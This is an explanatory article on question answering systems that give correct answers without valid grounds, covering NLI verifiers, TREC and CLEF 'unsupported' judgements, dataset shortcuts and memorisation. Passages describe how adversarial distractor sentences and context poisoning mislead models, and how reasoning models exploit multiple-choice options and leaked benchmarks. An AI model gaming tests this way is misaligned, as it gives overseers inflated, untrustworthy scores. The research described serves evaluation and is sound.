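# Right answers for the wrong reason in question answering, and how verifiers and natural language inference detect them

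## What it means for a correct answer to lack valid grounds

A question answering (QA) system takes a question, usually with one or more passages of text, and returns an answer. Developers test these systems on datasets that list a correct answer to each question, called the gold answer, and count how often the system's answers match. A system can do well on this test and still have poor grounds for its answers. The text it shows with an answer may not support it, the system may have ignored that text, or it may have reasoned badly and still reached the correct answer. Researchers call such an answer right for the wrong reason.

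Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, discuss the question "Who plays the bad guy in the Good Place?", about an American television comedy. It comes from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that real users asked. The answer, Ted Danson, is correct. In the sentence that contains his name, a woman called Eleanor Shellstrop wakes up in the afterlife, and Michael, Danson's character, introduces her to a heavenly utopia he designed. Nothing in the sentence identifies Michael as the bad guy, so a reader needs other knowledge of the series to confirm the answer.

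Natural language inference (NLI) offers a precise way to describe what is missing. It is the task of deciding how two pieces of text relate: a premise, which the reader takes as given, and a hypothesis, which the reader tests against it. Here the premise is the sentence about Eleanor and Michael, lightly rewritten so that it makes sense outside its paragraph. The hypothesis joins the question and the answer into one statement, "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place." NLI has three labels for such a pair:

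- *Entailment*: a reader who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true.
- *Contradiction*: that reader would conclude that it is false.
- *Neutral*: the premise does not settle the matter.

A premise that described Michael as the villain of the series would entail the hypothesis, and one in which another actor played the villain would contradict it. The actual premise does neither. Chen and colleagues' method rejected the answer because its NLI model found no entailment. This rejection concerns only whether the text supports the answer, so the answer may still be true.

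An NLI model in this role is a verifier, a second model or procedure that scores an answer after the QA system has produced it. The score serves as a measure of confidence. Chen and colleagues measure the QA model's confidence by the probability it gives to the text it selected, and the NLI model's by the probability of entailment. A system with a confidence score can answer only when the score is high and abstain otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets 3 of them wrong has a coverage of 20% and a risk of 15%.

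### Why the usual scores miss the fault

The usual scores for short answers are exact match and F1. Exact match is 1 if the system's answer and the gold answer are the same string, apart from details such as capital letters and punctuation, and 0 if they are not. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let P be the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the gold answer, and R the share of words in the gold answer that also occur in the system's. Then

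F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A question in Chen and colleagues' data asks which Missouri town calls itself the Live Music Show Capital. If the gold answer is "Branson, Missouri" and the system returns "Branson", exact match is 0, precision is 1, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 2/3.

"Ted Danson" scores 1 on both measures. It would still score 1 if the passage were replaced with unrelated text, because neither formula includes the passage. Newer scoring methods allow more variation in wording but also leave out the passage. For example, *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) scores answers in two ways: by checking whether the gold answer occurs inside the system's answer, and by using a language model to judge whether the two mean the same thing.

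The gap also affects a verifier's measured performance. Suppose the Ted Danson answer is among the 20 in the example above, and a verifier withholds it because the passage is insufficient. The system now answers 19 questions and still gets 3 wrong. Coverage has fallen to 19% and risk has risen to about 16%. Both measures are worse, but whether a user is worse off depends on what they wanted the passage for.

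### Correctness and support as separate properties

An answer can be correct or incorrect, and the text can support it or fail to, which gives four combinations. Choi and colleagues counted all four in October 2026. They gave 1,680 questions to each of ten language models, for a total of 16,800 answers. The questions concerned a simulated retail business with tables of products and orders and large collections of sales scripts, customer reviews and inquiries. The models used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches material and a language model answers from it. An independent judge, which the paper doesn't name, checked whether the retrieved evidence supported every claim in the answer, without seeing the gold answer.

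| | Supported by the retrieved evidence | Not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,057 (42.0%) | 148 (0.9%) | 7,205 |
| Incorrect | 4,145 (24.7%) | 5,450 (32.4%) | 9,595 |
| Total | 11,202 | 5,598 | 16,800 |

Only 148 answers, about 2% of the correct ones, were correct without support, as in the Ted Danson example. Choi and colleagues conclude that a correct answer on their benchmark reflects the evidence rather than guessing or prior knowledge. The rate is low largely because a simulator invented the sellers and buyers. One question asks for the average product review rating of the seller who promoted a certain brand of tinned vegetables, and the answer is 3.41. No model can have learned that figure in training, and few would guess it. The product catalogue comes from real Amazon listings, so a little recall is possible. But the low rate was measured on private records, and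 it is a poor guide to questions about well-known facts, where a model may know the answer before it has read anything.

The 4,145 answers that were supported but incorrect are a bigger and perhaps more surprising group, making up 37% of all supported answers. This could happen with the tinned-vegetables question if a system picked the wrong seller and accurately reported that seller's rating. The evidence would support its claim, but the claim would answer a different question. The judge examined the claims in the answer. A stricter test that joins the question and answer into one hypothesis, as in NLI, ought to catch this error. Some of the 4,145 may also be mistakes by the judge. Choi and colleagues had people label 2,500 answers, but for correctness rather than support.

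So neither support nor correctness guarantees the other. In this study, however, only 148 of the 5,598 unsupported answers were correct, so a verifier that rejected all of them would have lost very few correct answers.

### The "unsupported" judgement at TREC and CLEF

People who judged QA systems by hand encountered this distinction at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a workshop series that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. TREC added a question answering track in 1999, in which systems had to return an answer string and the identifier of a newspaper document. By the following year, assessors had three labels: incorrect, correct and not supported. According to NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation*, "strict" scoring treated true but unsupported answers as wrong. The same guidelines told assessors to accept an answer that the document supported, even if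 the document was mistaken.

Voorhees's *Evaluating the Evaluation* describes four labels for answers in the 2002 track. An answer string was "not supported" if it contained a correct answer but the accompanying document did not back it, and "not exact" if the answer was supported but the string had too many or too few words. The other two labels were "wrong" and "right", and only "right" answers counted towards the score.

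Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, gives an example much like the Ted Danson case. The question asks who the first black heavyweight champion was, and the answer, Jack Johnson, is correct. The document describes a later boxer, Louis, as the first African-American heavyweight since Johnson to get close to the crown. A reader can infer from this that Johnson came before Louis, but has to know already that Johnson was champion and that no black boxer had been champion before him.

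The 2006 TREC track had 403 short factual questions, and two assessors judged each response. NIST's *QA track, main task results* lists 122 fully correct answers and 18 unsupported ones for a run by the University of Edinburgh, and 54 and 10 respectively for a weaker run by the Italian institute ITC-irst. In both runs, roughly one in seven of the otherwise correct answers lacked a document to support it, a much higher proportion than in the retail study. These are two of 59 runs, so they give only a rough idea of how common such answers were.

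Some systems were prone to do badly because they found their answers on the web and then searched the newspaper collection for a document to attach, a step Lin calls projection. One such system could not find a supporting document for about a quarter of its otherwise correct answers. Only about 75 of every 100 such answers deserve credit, so Lin warns that scores based on answer strings alone could be as much as a third too high.

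A program can instead check the system's document against a list of documents known to contain the answer, but this remedy makes the opposite error of rejecting documents that do support the answer. Lin reports that a person worked through 100 of the questions from 2002 by hand and found an answer to each in the collection. The automatic check gave this nearly perfect set of answers a score of 0.53. The lists averaged about four documents per question and left out many others that supported the answer equally well, so a person or a program has to read a document to tell whether it supports an answer.

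Assessors sometimes disagree about whether a document supports a correct answer. For the 2002 track, three assessors independently judged 15,948 pairs of answer and document. In 3,725 cases at least one of them chose a label other than "wrong", and in 1,886 of those the three did not all agree. By Voorhees's count, 606 of the disagreements involved the label "unsupported". In 228 of these, the only labels chosen were "right" and "unsupported", so all three assessors accepted the answer but disagreed about whether the document supported it. The ranking of the competing systems changed little from one set of assessors to another, but such disagreements matter more for a verifier, which has to decide about one answer at a time.

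The Cross-Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF), the European counterpart of TREC, also used the term "unsupported", but more narrowly. Magnini, Giampiccolo and colleagues (2007), in *Overview of the CLEF 2006 Multilingual Question Answering Track*, explain that systems now had to supply short snippets of text with each answer. Assessors marked an answer unsupported if the document identifier was missing or wrong, or if the snippet did not contain the exact answer. Read literally, this definition would not count the Ted Danson answer as unsupported, because the sentence contains his name. The twelve runs that drew on English documents produced 326 right answers and 130 unsupported ones. Two of those runs accounted for 71 of the unsupported answers, and one of the two had 7 right answers and 37 unsupported ones. These counts may reflect poor bookkeeping as much as poor evidence, and they are not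 comparable with the TREC counts. A companion task, UNED's *Answer Validation Exercise*, merged the categories further by using the label "rejected" for both incorrect answers and those without enough evidence.

TREC also came to recognise the reverse case, in which a document supports an answer that is not the right one. Dang, Lin and Kelly, in *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track*, recall that assessors used to accept "Ronald Reagan" as the president of the United States if the document dated from 1987, even when later documents in the collection named George Bush. From 2006 such an outdated answer was only "locally correct" and no longer counted towards a system's accuracy.

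### Three faults under one name

All the judgements so far compare an answer with a text, and the one fault they identify is that the text does not support the answer. This is what Chen and colleagues mean by the right answer for the wrong reason. Their NLI model receives only a premise and a hypothesis, so it can establish that the sentence about Eleanor and Michael is insufficient, but not how the QA system chose Ted Danson.

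A different fault is that *the model did not use the text*. Suppose a web-based system at TREC finds "Jack Johnson" on a web page, then searches the newspapers and returns an article that plainly calls him the first black heavyweight champion. The assessor marks the answer right, and a reader who checks the article will be satisfied. Yet the article played no part in producing the answer, and the system would have returned the same name if the article had named someone else. A language model that answers from memory and attaches a suitable passage has the same fault. Comparing the answer with the passage cannot reveal this. The investigator has to intervene, for instance by altering or removing the passage and checking whether the answer changes. A citation is called faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it.

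The remaining fault, that *the reasoning is unsound*, can occur even when the evidence is sufficient and the system has used it. Another of the retail questions asks which buyer has the highest conversion rate among those who gave the seller Diana G. her lowest product-quality rating. A sound method finds that group of buyers first and then compares their rates. A system that skips the first step and picks the buyer with the highest rate overall will still match the gold answer if that buyer happens to belong to the group, and the records, taken together, will support the answer. The same method would fail on a similar question where the buyer with the highest overall rate is outside the group.

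An audit by Choi and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell from the number of steps whether a correct answer has valid grounds. They counted the database queries and text searches behind each correct answer. Of the correct answers to questions designed to need two steps, 12.7% took only one, and of those designed to need three, about 16% took fewer. These shorter routes may still be valid, since a single well-written database query can replace two simpler ones. About 5% of correct runs used a source other than the expected one, mostly because the same information appeared in two places, and Choi and colleagues accepted those routes as valid. A step count can suggest which answers deserve a closer look, but someone has to examine the steps themselves to find out whether the reasoning holds.

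People disagree on which of these faults matters. Chen and colleagues prefer to reject an answer that the text does not support, while Lin notes that support "is not intrinsic to question answering". Others focus on whether the model used its evidence, or on whether each step of its reasoning is sound.

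## How question answering models come to be right without grounds

Training adjusts a QA model until it gives the gold answers to a large set of questions. This rewards a correct answer however the model arrived at it, so the model can learn to match words or recall names instead of learning to read. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers identified most of the ways this happens, usually by changing the question or the passage and checking whether the answer changed. Current language models showed several of the same shortcuts in tests from 2025 and 2026.

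### Matching words between question and passage

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has 107,785 questions, each about one paragraph of Wikipedia, and every answer is a stretch of text from that paragraph. In 2017 the best system had an F1 score of 84.7 out of 100, not far below the human score of 91.2. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) doubted that such systems understood what they read. In one of their examples, a paragraph says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. The question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game, and one system correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. The new sentence was irrelevant to the question, but the system changed its answer to "Jeff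 Dean".

A program drafted these sentences. It changed some words in the question so that it was about something else, chose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, and combined the altered question and fake answer into a statement. For example, a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer. If several sentences remained for a question, Jia and Liang used the one that led the model to give the worst answer.

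When Jia and Liang added the most damaging sentence, the average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With a randomly chosen sentence instead, the average was still only about 47, while people's scores dropped slightly, from 92.6 to 89.2. In a closer study of four systems, when an answer changed from right to wrong, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

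The paragraph did support "John Elway", but the system chose it without being able to tell a sentence that answered the question from one that only shared its words. Even the answers that stayed correct may have depended on word matching. Of the questions one system still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. But the fall in F1 does not measure how many of the original answers came from word matching alone, because a system that partly understands a paragraph may still choose a decoy that closely resembles the question.

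Training on altered paragraphs helped less than it first seemed to. One system's F1 on the attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but fell to 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers. They concluded that the system had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

Current language models are less easily misled by sentences that only loosely resemble the evidence. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model had to find a number in a long text among as many as 100 distracting sentences. Its accuracy stayed at 100% when those sentences gave a number under another label, such as "backup code", but fell to between 0% and 7% when they were identical to the evidence except for the number. A person could not tell which of two such sentences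 to believe either, so the drop is weaker evidence against the model than it may seem. The sentence about Jeff Dean is closer to the ones with a different label.

Misleading passages still lower accuracy on realistic questions. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) used questions from four datasets, including Natural Questions, and mixed the passage that held the answer with others on related topics. A language model had first removed any of these others that also gave the answer. Accuracy fell as the share of misleading passages grew, and the first tenth of them caused a disproportionate part of the drop. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The more closely a distracting passage resembled the question, the less accurate these models were and the longer they reasoned.

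### Answering from part of the input

A model that ignores the passage, or even the question, can do surprisingly well on some datasets. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) made two altered versions of each of several datasets. One version kept each passage and its answer but replaced the question with a random one, so only the passage could help. The other kept each question but paired it with a random passage. The table gives some of their scores as percentages. The models differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

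| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN news articles (accuracy) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What (accuracy) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns (accuracy) | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs (accuracy) | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |

The Children's Book Test gives twenty sentences from a story and asks for the missing word in the next one, with ten words to choose from. For verbs, a model that wasn't given the story did slightly better than one that was. Who-did-What asks which person is missing from the first sentence of a news article, and a model that never saw that sentence was right about half the time. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models learn facts about particular people. The CNN dataset replaces names with neutral labels to guard against this, and partial input was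 much less useful there.

SQuAD does best in this comparison, although SQuAD systems did badly in Jia and Liang's test. These results are compatible because a model that matches words between the question and the paragraph needs both, and will fail when given only one. A low partial-input score therefore does not show that a dataset requires understanding. A high score shows that a model with the full input could ignore part of it and still score well, but not that it does so. NLI datasets have a similar weakness, which matters for verifiers trained on them.

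A model can more easily be right without grounds when it chooses from a list of possible answers. In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model on WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset, without showing it any documents. It chose correctly 59.7% of the time, while the best full system in their comparison scored 64.8%. In one of their examples, the question asks for a person's employer, and only one option, the National Autonomous University of Mexico, is an organisation.

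Reasoning models can still choose right answers from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve language models the options from three benchmarks without the questions. All twelve scored well above chance. The best reported result was 55.7%, by GPT-5 on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above what they scored on the same questions without options.

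Balepur and colleagues dispute the usual view that success of this kind reflects a flaw in the dataset or the model. They read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it guessed what the question was and then answered it. Where the traces contained such a guess, it matched the real question in 83% of the successful cases and 9% of the failures. Working out the question takes knowledge of the subject, so it is hard to call the resulting answer groundless. This argument assumes that a written trace reflects how the model chose. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed test questions, makes a similar distinction. It flags a question only if models can answer it from the options and their guess at the question is wrong.

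### Skipping steps in multi-hop questions

Multi-hop questions are meant to require combining several facts, but a model can sometimes answer them by a shortcut. In HotpotQA, the best-known multi-hop dataset, each of about 113,000 questions has two gold paragraphs, and answering should require both. The standard form adds eight distractor paragraphs. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain nature reserve protects. One gold paragraph says that the reserve protects bonobos, and the other says that the bonobo was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can take the answer from it without identifying which animal the reserve protects.

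This example comes from *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019). They built a model that reads each paragraph separately and so cannot combine them. It reached an F1 of 67.1, close to the best published score of 69.8. People could take the same shortcut. On 200 questions whose paragraphs share a linking entity, such as the bonobo, their F1 was 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 with one of the gold paragraphs removed. Min and colleagues also examined 100 questions of this type and judged that only 27 needed more than one step. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as with the bonobo. Another 26 contained more detail than a reader needed. One of these describes a company's founder as an American industrialist and the father of modern American shipbuilding, which is unnecessary because the company had only one founder.

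Chen and Durrett reached a similar conclusion with a model that scores each sentence separately. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, against 5.4% for a random choice. Finding the sentence is easier than giving the answer, so the score overstates what the model could do as a QA system. One question is in which city a hotel company connected with the Oberoi family has its head office. A reader should first learn that the family runs the Oberoi Group, but the sentence about the group's head office in Delhi shares so many words with the question that a model can find it without that step.

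These experiments show that shortcuts exist, but not how much a particular model depends on them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, designed a test for that. DiRe stands for disconnected reasoning, which means using each fact without reference to the others. Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. The answer, India, depends on two facts, that the Cold War started in 1947 and that India became independent in the same year. The test works as follows:

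1. Remove the fact about the Cold War, ask the question, and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Restore that fact, remove the one about India, and ask again.
3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence and compare it with the gold answer.

The model never processes both facts together, so if its final answer is "India", it did not reach that answer by combining them. It may have picked the only country with a date of independence. A model that needs to connect the facts should do worse when either is missing.

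The test needs more rounds when a question has more than two supporting facts. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n facts into two groups, and for each division the test removes each group in turn. If the model succeeds on any one division, that counts as disconnected reasoning. To estimate how much of a model's score depends on such reasoning, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of its normal score and its test score for each question. They attribute the rest of the normal score to joining the facts.

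XLNet, a strong language model at the time, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after this subtraction. A much simpler model kept about as many points, so XLNet's higher score came mostly from better disconnected reasoning. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues also tested a model that could read only one paragraph at a time. Its test score was almost the same as its normal score, as expected.

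They also proposed a harder version of the dataset, in which a model gets credit only if it also detects when a necessary fact is missing. This lowered the F1 that a model could earn by disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7. But they admit their test is unfair to a model that has already learned one of the facts. If a model has learned when the Cold War started, it can properly combine that date with a passage about India, and the test will still count the result as disconnected. This is a bigger problem with current language models, which have learned many more facts.

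The same researchers then built a dataset that should require connected reasoning, *MuSiQue* (2021), by joining single-step questions into chains in which answering one question requires the answer to another. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models on it: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. On average, the models answered 87.4% of the questions correctly with the full text and 65.4% with one gold paragraph removed. Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text made almost no difference.

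Tao and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly with the full text, and calculated how often removing a gold fact led to a wrong answer. This happened in 27.4% of removals on MuSiQue and 16.6% on HotpotQA, so answers stayed correct after about 73% and 83% of removals, respectively. Current models can clearly still skip steps, but an answer may stay correct for several reasons. The model may remember the answer, find the same information elsewhere in the text, or follow a surface cue. It may also have used the fact when it was there, and found another way to the answer only after it was removed.

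### Training on passages that merely contain the answer

Some datasets teach a model to answer when it should not. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 95,000 question-answer pairs from trivia websites. The pairs came without passages, so they ran each question through a search engine and kept the top results, along with Wikipedia articles about the people and things in the question. They then discarded any document that did not contain the answer string. This is a form of distant supervision, in which an automatic rule labels the training examples instead of a person. The rule used here relies on the assumption that a document containing the answer also answers the question.

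One question asks which 1961 film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. A document that describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film by J. Lee Thompson passes the filter even though it never mentions the campaign. Training rewards a model for returning the title from such a document and penalizes any other answer.

Joshi and colleagues had a person check a sample of the questions, and the documents were sufficient to answer 79.7% of those with Wikipedia articles and 75.4% of those with web pages. The standard was fairly lenient. For a question asking who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement in Utah and founded Salt Lake City, a document could count as sufficient if it said only that Brigham Young founded the city. As an NLI premise, that would not entail a hypothesis that includes the presidency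 and the settlement, so the share of documents that entail the full statement is probably lower than these figures.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem when they examined cases where their verifier disagreed with the gold answers. In a sample from TriviaQA, the verifier rejected 74 correct answers, and they attributed 42 of these rejections to a passage that lacked the necessary information. The same was true of 23 of 77 rejections on Natural Questions, but only 2 of 69 on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. SQuAD's annotators worked from a given document, whereas the passages for the other two datasets came from searches. In one case, the question is who developed the central processing unit and the answer is John von Neumann, but the passage says only that in 1945 he distributed a report on a computer called the EDVAC.

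Chen and colleagues conclude that QA datasets encourage models to answer without sufficient context. This is plausible, but their figures do not establish it for TriviaQA. They trained their QA model on Natural Questions, so the 42 cases show that TriviaQA contains weak passages, but not what a model learns from them. A direct test would be to train one model on all the documents and another only on those a person had checked, then compare how often each answers from an insufficient passage. The same criticism applies to their verifier's training data, because they labelled a pair from Natural Questions as entailed whenever the QA model's answer was correct. It is unclear how much this kind of training still affects language models, which learn from far more text than any QA dataset contains.

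### Remembering the answer

A model may also have learned the answer in training, before it is given the passage. The simplest case is a test question that also occurs in the training data. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, looked for such repeats in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The datasets contained no exact duplicates, so annotators took 1,000 test questions from each and compared them with training questions that had similar answers. Depending on the dataset, between 27.5% and 33.6% had a paraphrase in the training data. Most pairs differed by only a word or two, as in "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

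They then scored several models separately on questions repeated from training, new questions whose answers had occurred in training, and new questions with new answers. The table gives exact match scores on Natural Questions as percentages. BART and T5 answered without consulting any text, while Fusion-in-Decoder first retrieved 100 passages from Wikipedia. The last row gives the scores of a program that copies the answer to the most similar training question.

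| Model | All questions | Repeated question | New question, known answer | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| T5 | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Copying program | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART could do almost nothing except repeat answers it had learned in training, and the copying program did slightly better than BART overall. Retrieval helped a lot with new questions, but Fusion-in-Decoder was still about twice as accurate on repeated questions as on those where both question and answer were new. Memory may not explain all of this difference. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, are less likely to appear when both question and answer are new, so those questions may be harder anyway.

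Language models learn from such large collections of text that the text may include the test itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked for this in four base models, which have had only their initial training on text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, let it continue writing after its answer, and looked for other questions from the same test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test, word for word with their options and answers. The other three models reproduced none. Marking all the reproduced questions as wrong lowered ERNIE's score from 98.6% to 14.2%. The adjusted score may be too low, since the model might have answered some of those questions correctly without having seen them.

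On TriviaQA no model reproduced more than 0.3% of the questions exactly, ignoring capital letters and spacing. This means that the models did not recite the test, though they may well have known many of the answers from elsewhere. Looser criteria give much higher rates. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) asked six models to fill in hidden parts of 513 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and counted an average of 72.5% as memorised. The exact-match study, which tested different models, found a rate of at most 6.9% on MMLU. The higher count includes cases where only half of the words or word fragments matched, which a model with a good knowledge of the subject might manage for a question it had never seen. A better sign of memorisation is that most of the six models were less accurate on reworded questions.

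A model may have learned the fact that answers a question it has never seen. In a multi-hop question, it can then go directly from the first entity to the last, skipping the intermediate steps. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes research in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three without such direct links.

Tao and colleagues found more evidence by rewriting MuSiQue questions with invented names that a model cannot have seen in training. On a sample of 73 questions, the share of removals that led to a wrong answer rose from 23.3% to 57.9%, while accuracy with the full text hardly changed. Memory probably explains much of the difference, though the researchers also split some facts into smaller pieces, which may have had its own effect. They then added rival chains of facts. For example, if the text says that a man's son wrote a manuscript now in one museum, it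 also says that his nephew wrote one now in another, so the model cannot simply choose the only museum mentioned. With these additions, the share rose to 91.3%, and the models still answered 82.8% of the questions correctly with the full text. So current models can usually combine the facts in a text when they have to, but most of the original questions did not require it.

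## The view that the text shown must entail the answer

Neither training nor the usual scores require a QA model to have grounds for its answers, so some researchers require that, whenever the system gives an answer, the text shown with it must entail it. A system that follows this rule withholds every answer that the text does not entail, including true ones.

The main argument for the rule is that users can check an answer only against the passage shown with it. Someone who asks who developed the central processing unit (CPU) presumably does not already know, and has no gold answer to compare with the reply. If the passage settles the question, they can trust the answer as far as they trust the source. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the answer is correct, and the passage may mislead them by making a guess look well founded.

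A correct answer picked by chance also gives no reason to trust the system's next one. Zanzotto and Moschitti noted in *Experimenting a "general purpose" textual entailment learner in AVE*, written for a 2006 competition, that QA systems often return a correct answer with an inadequate text. Sometimes the inference needs a lot of background knowledge, and sometimes the system picked the answer by chance. Chen and colleagues likewise want to know whether answers are "truly correct", not just good enough to match an imperfect dataset.

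The rule withholds true answers when the text shown does not entail them. Chen and colleagues would accept this loss, but they acknowledge that the choice between an educated guess and no answer depends on the application, and they offer their method as a way for designers to make that choice explicitly.

### Entailment as a way to find more correct answers

Researchers used entailment in QA well before neural models were good at detecting it. Harabagiu and Hickl (2006), in *Methods for Using Textual Entailment in Open-Domain Question Answering*, drew on work in semantics that treats the relation between a question and its answers as a form of entailment. Their program compared a question with a candidate answer text and returned yes or no, with a confidence between 0 and 1.

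One of their questions was what Peter Minuit bought for the equivalent of $24. In the QA system's top-ranked text, Minuit gives some locals trinkets worth about $24 and leaves with "the whole island". The entailment program rejected this text, which never names the island. It accepted the sixth-ranked text, which explicitly states that he bought Manhattan, and that text moved to the top.

Harabagiu and Hickl tried the program at several points in the QA system. The table gives the accuracy on 335 short factual questions from TREC for which the system had identified the expected type of answer.

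| Use of entailment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Remove answers that fail the test and re-rank the rest | 44.1% |
| Re-rank passages before extracting answers from them | 52.4% |
| Compare the question with questions generated from the passages | 41.5% |
| A combination of these | 53.9% |

Using the entailment program to choose among candidate answers helped, even though the program was right on only about 75% of the pairs in a public test that year. But the table counts all correct answers, including any without adequate support.

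In *Towards Entailment-based Question Answering*, Kouylekov, Negri and colleagues (2006) went further and defined an answer as correct "if and only if" the text it comes from entails the affirmative form of the question, with the answer inserted. For example, the question "Which country did Iraq invade in 1990?" and the answer "Kuwait" give the affirmative form "Iraq invaded the country of Kuwait in 1990." The text is about a ship that entered the Red Sea soon after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and it entails the statement even though it mentions the invasion only in passing.

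Taken literally, this definition counts a true answer as incorrect if the text does not support it. It also counts a false answer as correct if the text supporting it is mistaken, as the TREC-9 guidelines did. Entailment works better as a condition for accepting an answer than as a definition of correctness.

### The Answer Validation Exercise

The Spanish university UNED turned this condition into a competition, the Answer Validation Exercise, which it organised at CLEF from 2006 to 2008. Participants received triplets, each with a question, an answer from a QA system and the text the system had offered in support. In one triplet, the question is "Who was Yasser Arafat?", the answer is "Palestine Liberation Organization Chairman", and the text is a news sentence that gives Arafat that title while reporting an appeal by President Clinton. A participant's program had to decide whether the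 answer was both correct and supported.

In the first year the organisers also supplied the hypotheses. They wrote a pattern by hand for each question, such as "Atlantis is" followed by a gap for the question "What is Atlantis", and a program filled the gap with each answer. From 2007 the exercise also covered the problem of generating hypotheses automatically. By 2008, a program had to give each answer one of these labels:

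- *VALIDATED*: the answer is correct and the text supports it.
- *SELECTED*: the answer is valid, and the program prefers it to the other answers to the same question.
- *REJECTED*: the answer is incorrect, or there is not enough evidence for it.

A program could select only one answer per question, and had to select one if it judged any valid. The organisers compared the selected answers with the results of the QA systems in the main CLEF track to estimate how much those systems could gain from a validator. They also gave programs credit for recognising when every answer to a question was bad.

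Most answers deserved rejection. SPARTE, a Spanish training collection that UNED built from human judgements of earlier CLEF answers, has 2,804 pairs of text and hypothesis, and the text entails the hypothesis in only 676 of them, or 24%. A useless program that rejected everything would therefore be right 76% of the time, so UNED scored programs with an F-measure that uses the same formula as F1 for answers. P is the share of accepted answers that deserved acceptance, and R is the share of deserving answers that the program accepted. A program that rejected everything would score 0, and one that accepted everything in SPARTE would score 0.39.

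Eleven groups submitted 38 runs in seven languages in 2006, and systems that used logic got the best results in their respective languages. Other methods did poorly. Kouylekov and colleagues represented the text T and the hypothesis H as trees of grammatical relations, and calculated the cost of turning one into the other by inserting, deleting and substituting words. Their score was

score(T, H) = cost of turning T into H / cost of building H from nothing.

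If the score was below a threshold, the program concluded that the text entailed the hypothesis. It accepted half of the answers it should have accepted, but only 30% of its acceptances were correct, for an F-measure of 0.38. Kouylekov and colleagues describe this as close to random. They had planned a component to turn document fragments into proper sentences and resolve references such as pronouns, but did not finish it in time. They blame much of the poor result on its absence, because their grammatical analysis needed well-formed text.

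Zanzotto and Moschitti examined whether a validator should learn from judged QA answers or from ordinary entailment examples. They split the exercise's 2,870 development pairs, of which 436 were positive, into two halves, then trained their program on one half and tested it on the other. Its best F-measures were 0.32 and 0.35 on the two halves. Training only on pairs from general entailment competitions gave 0.41 and 0.36. Accepting every pair would have scored about 0.26. The general examples were therefore at least as useful as the judged answers, although Zanzotto and Moschitti warn that their results varied too much for a firm conclusion.

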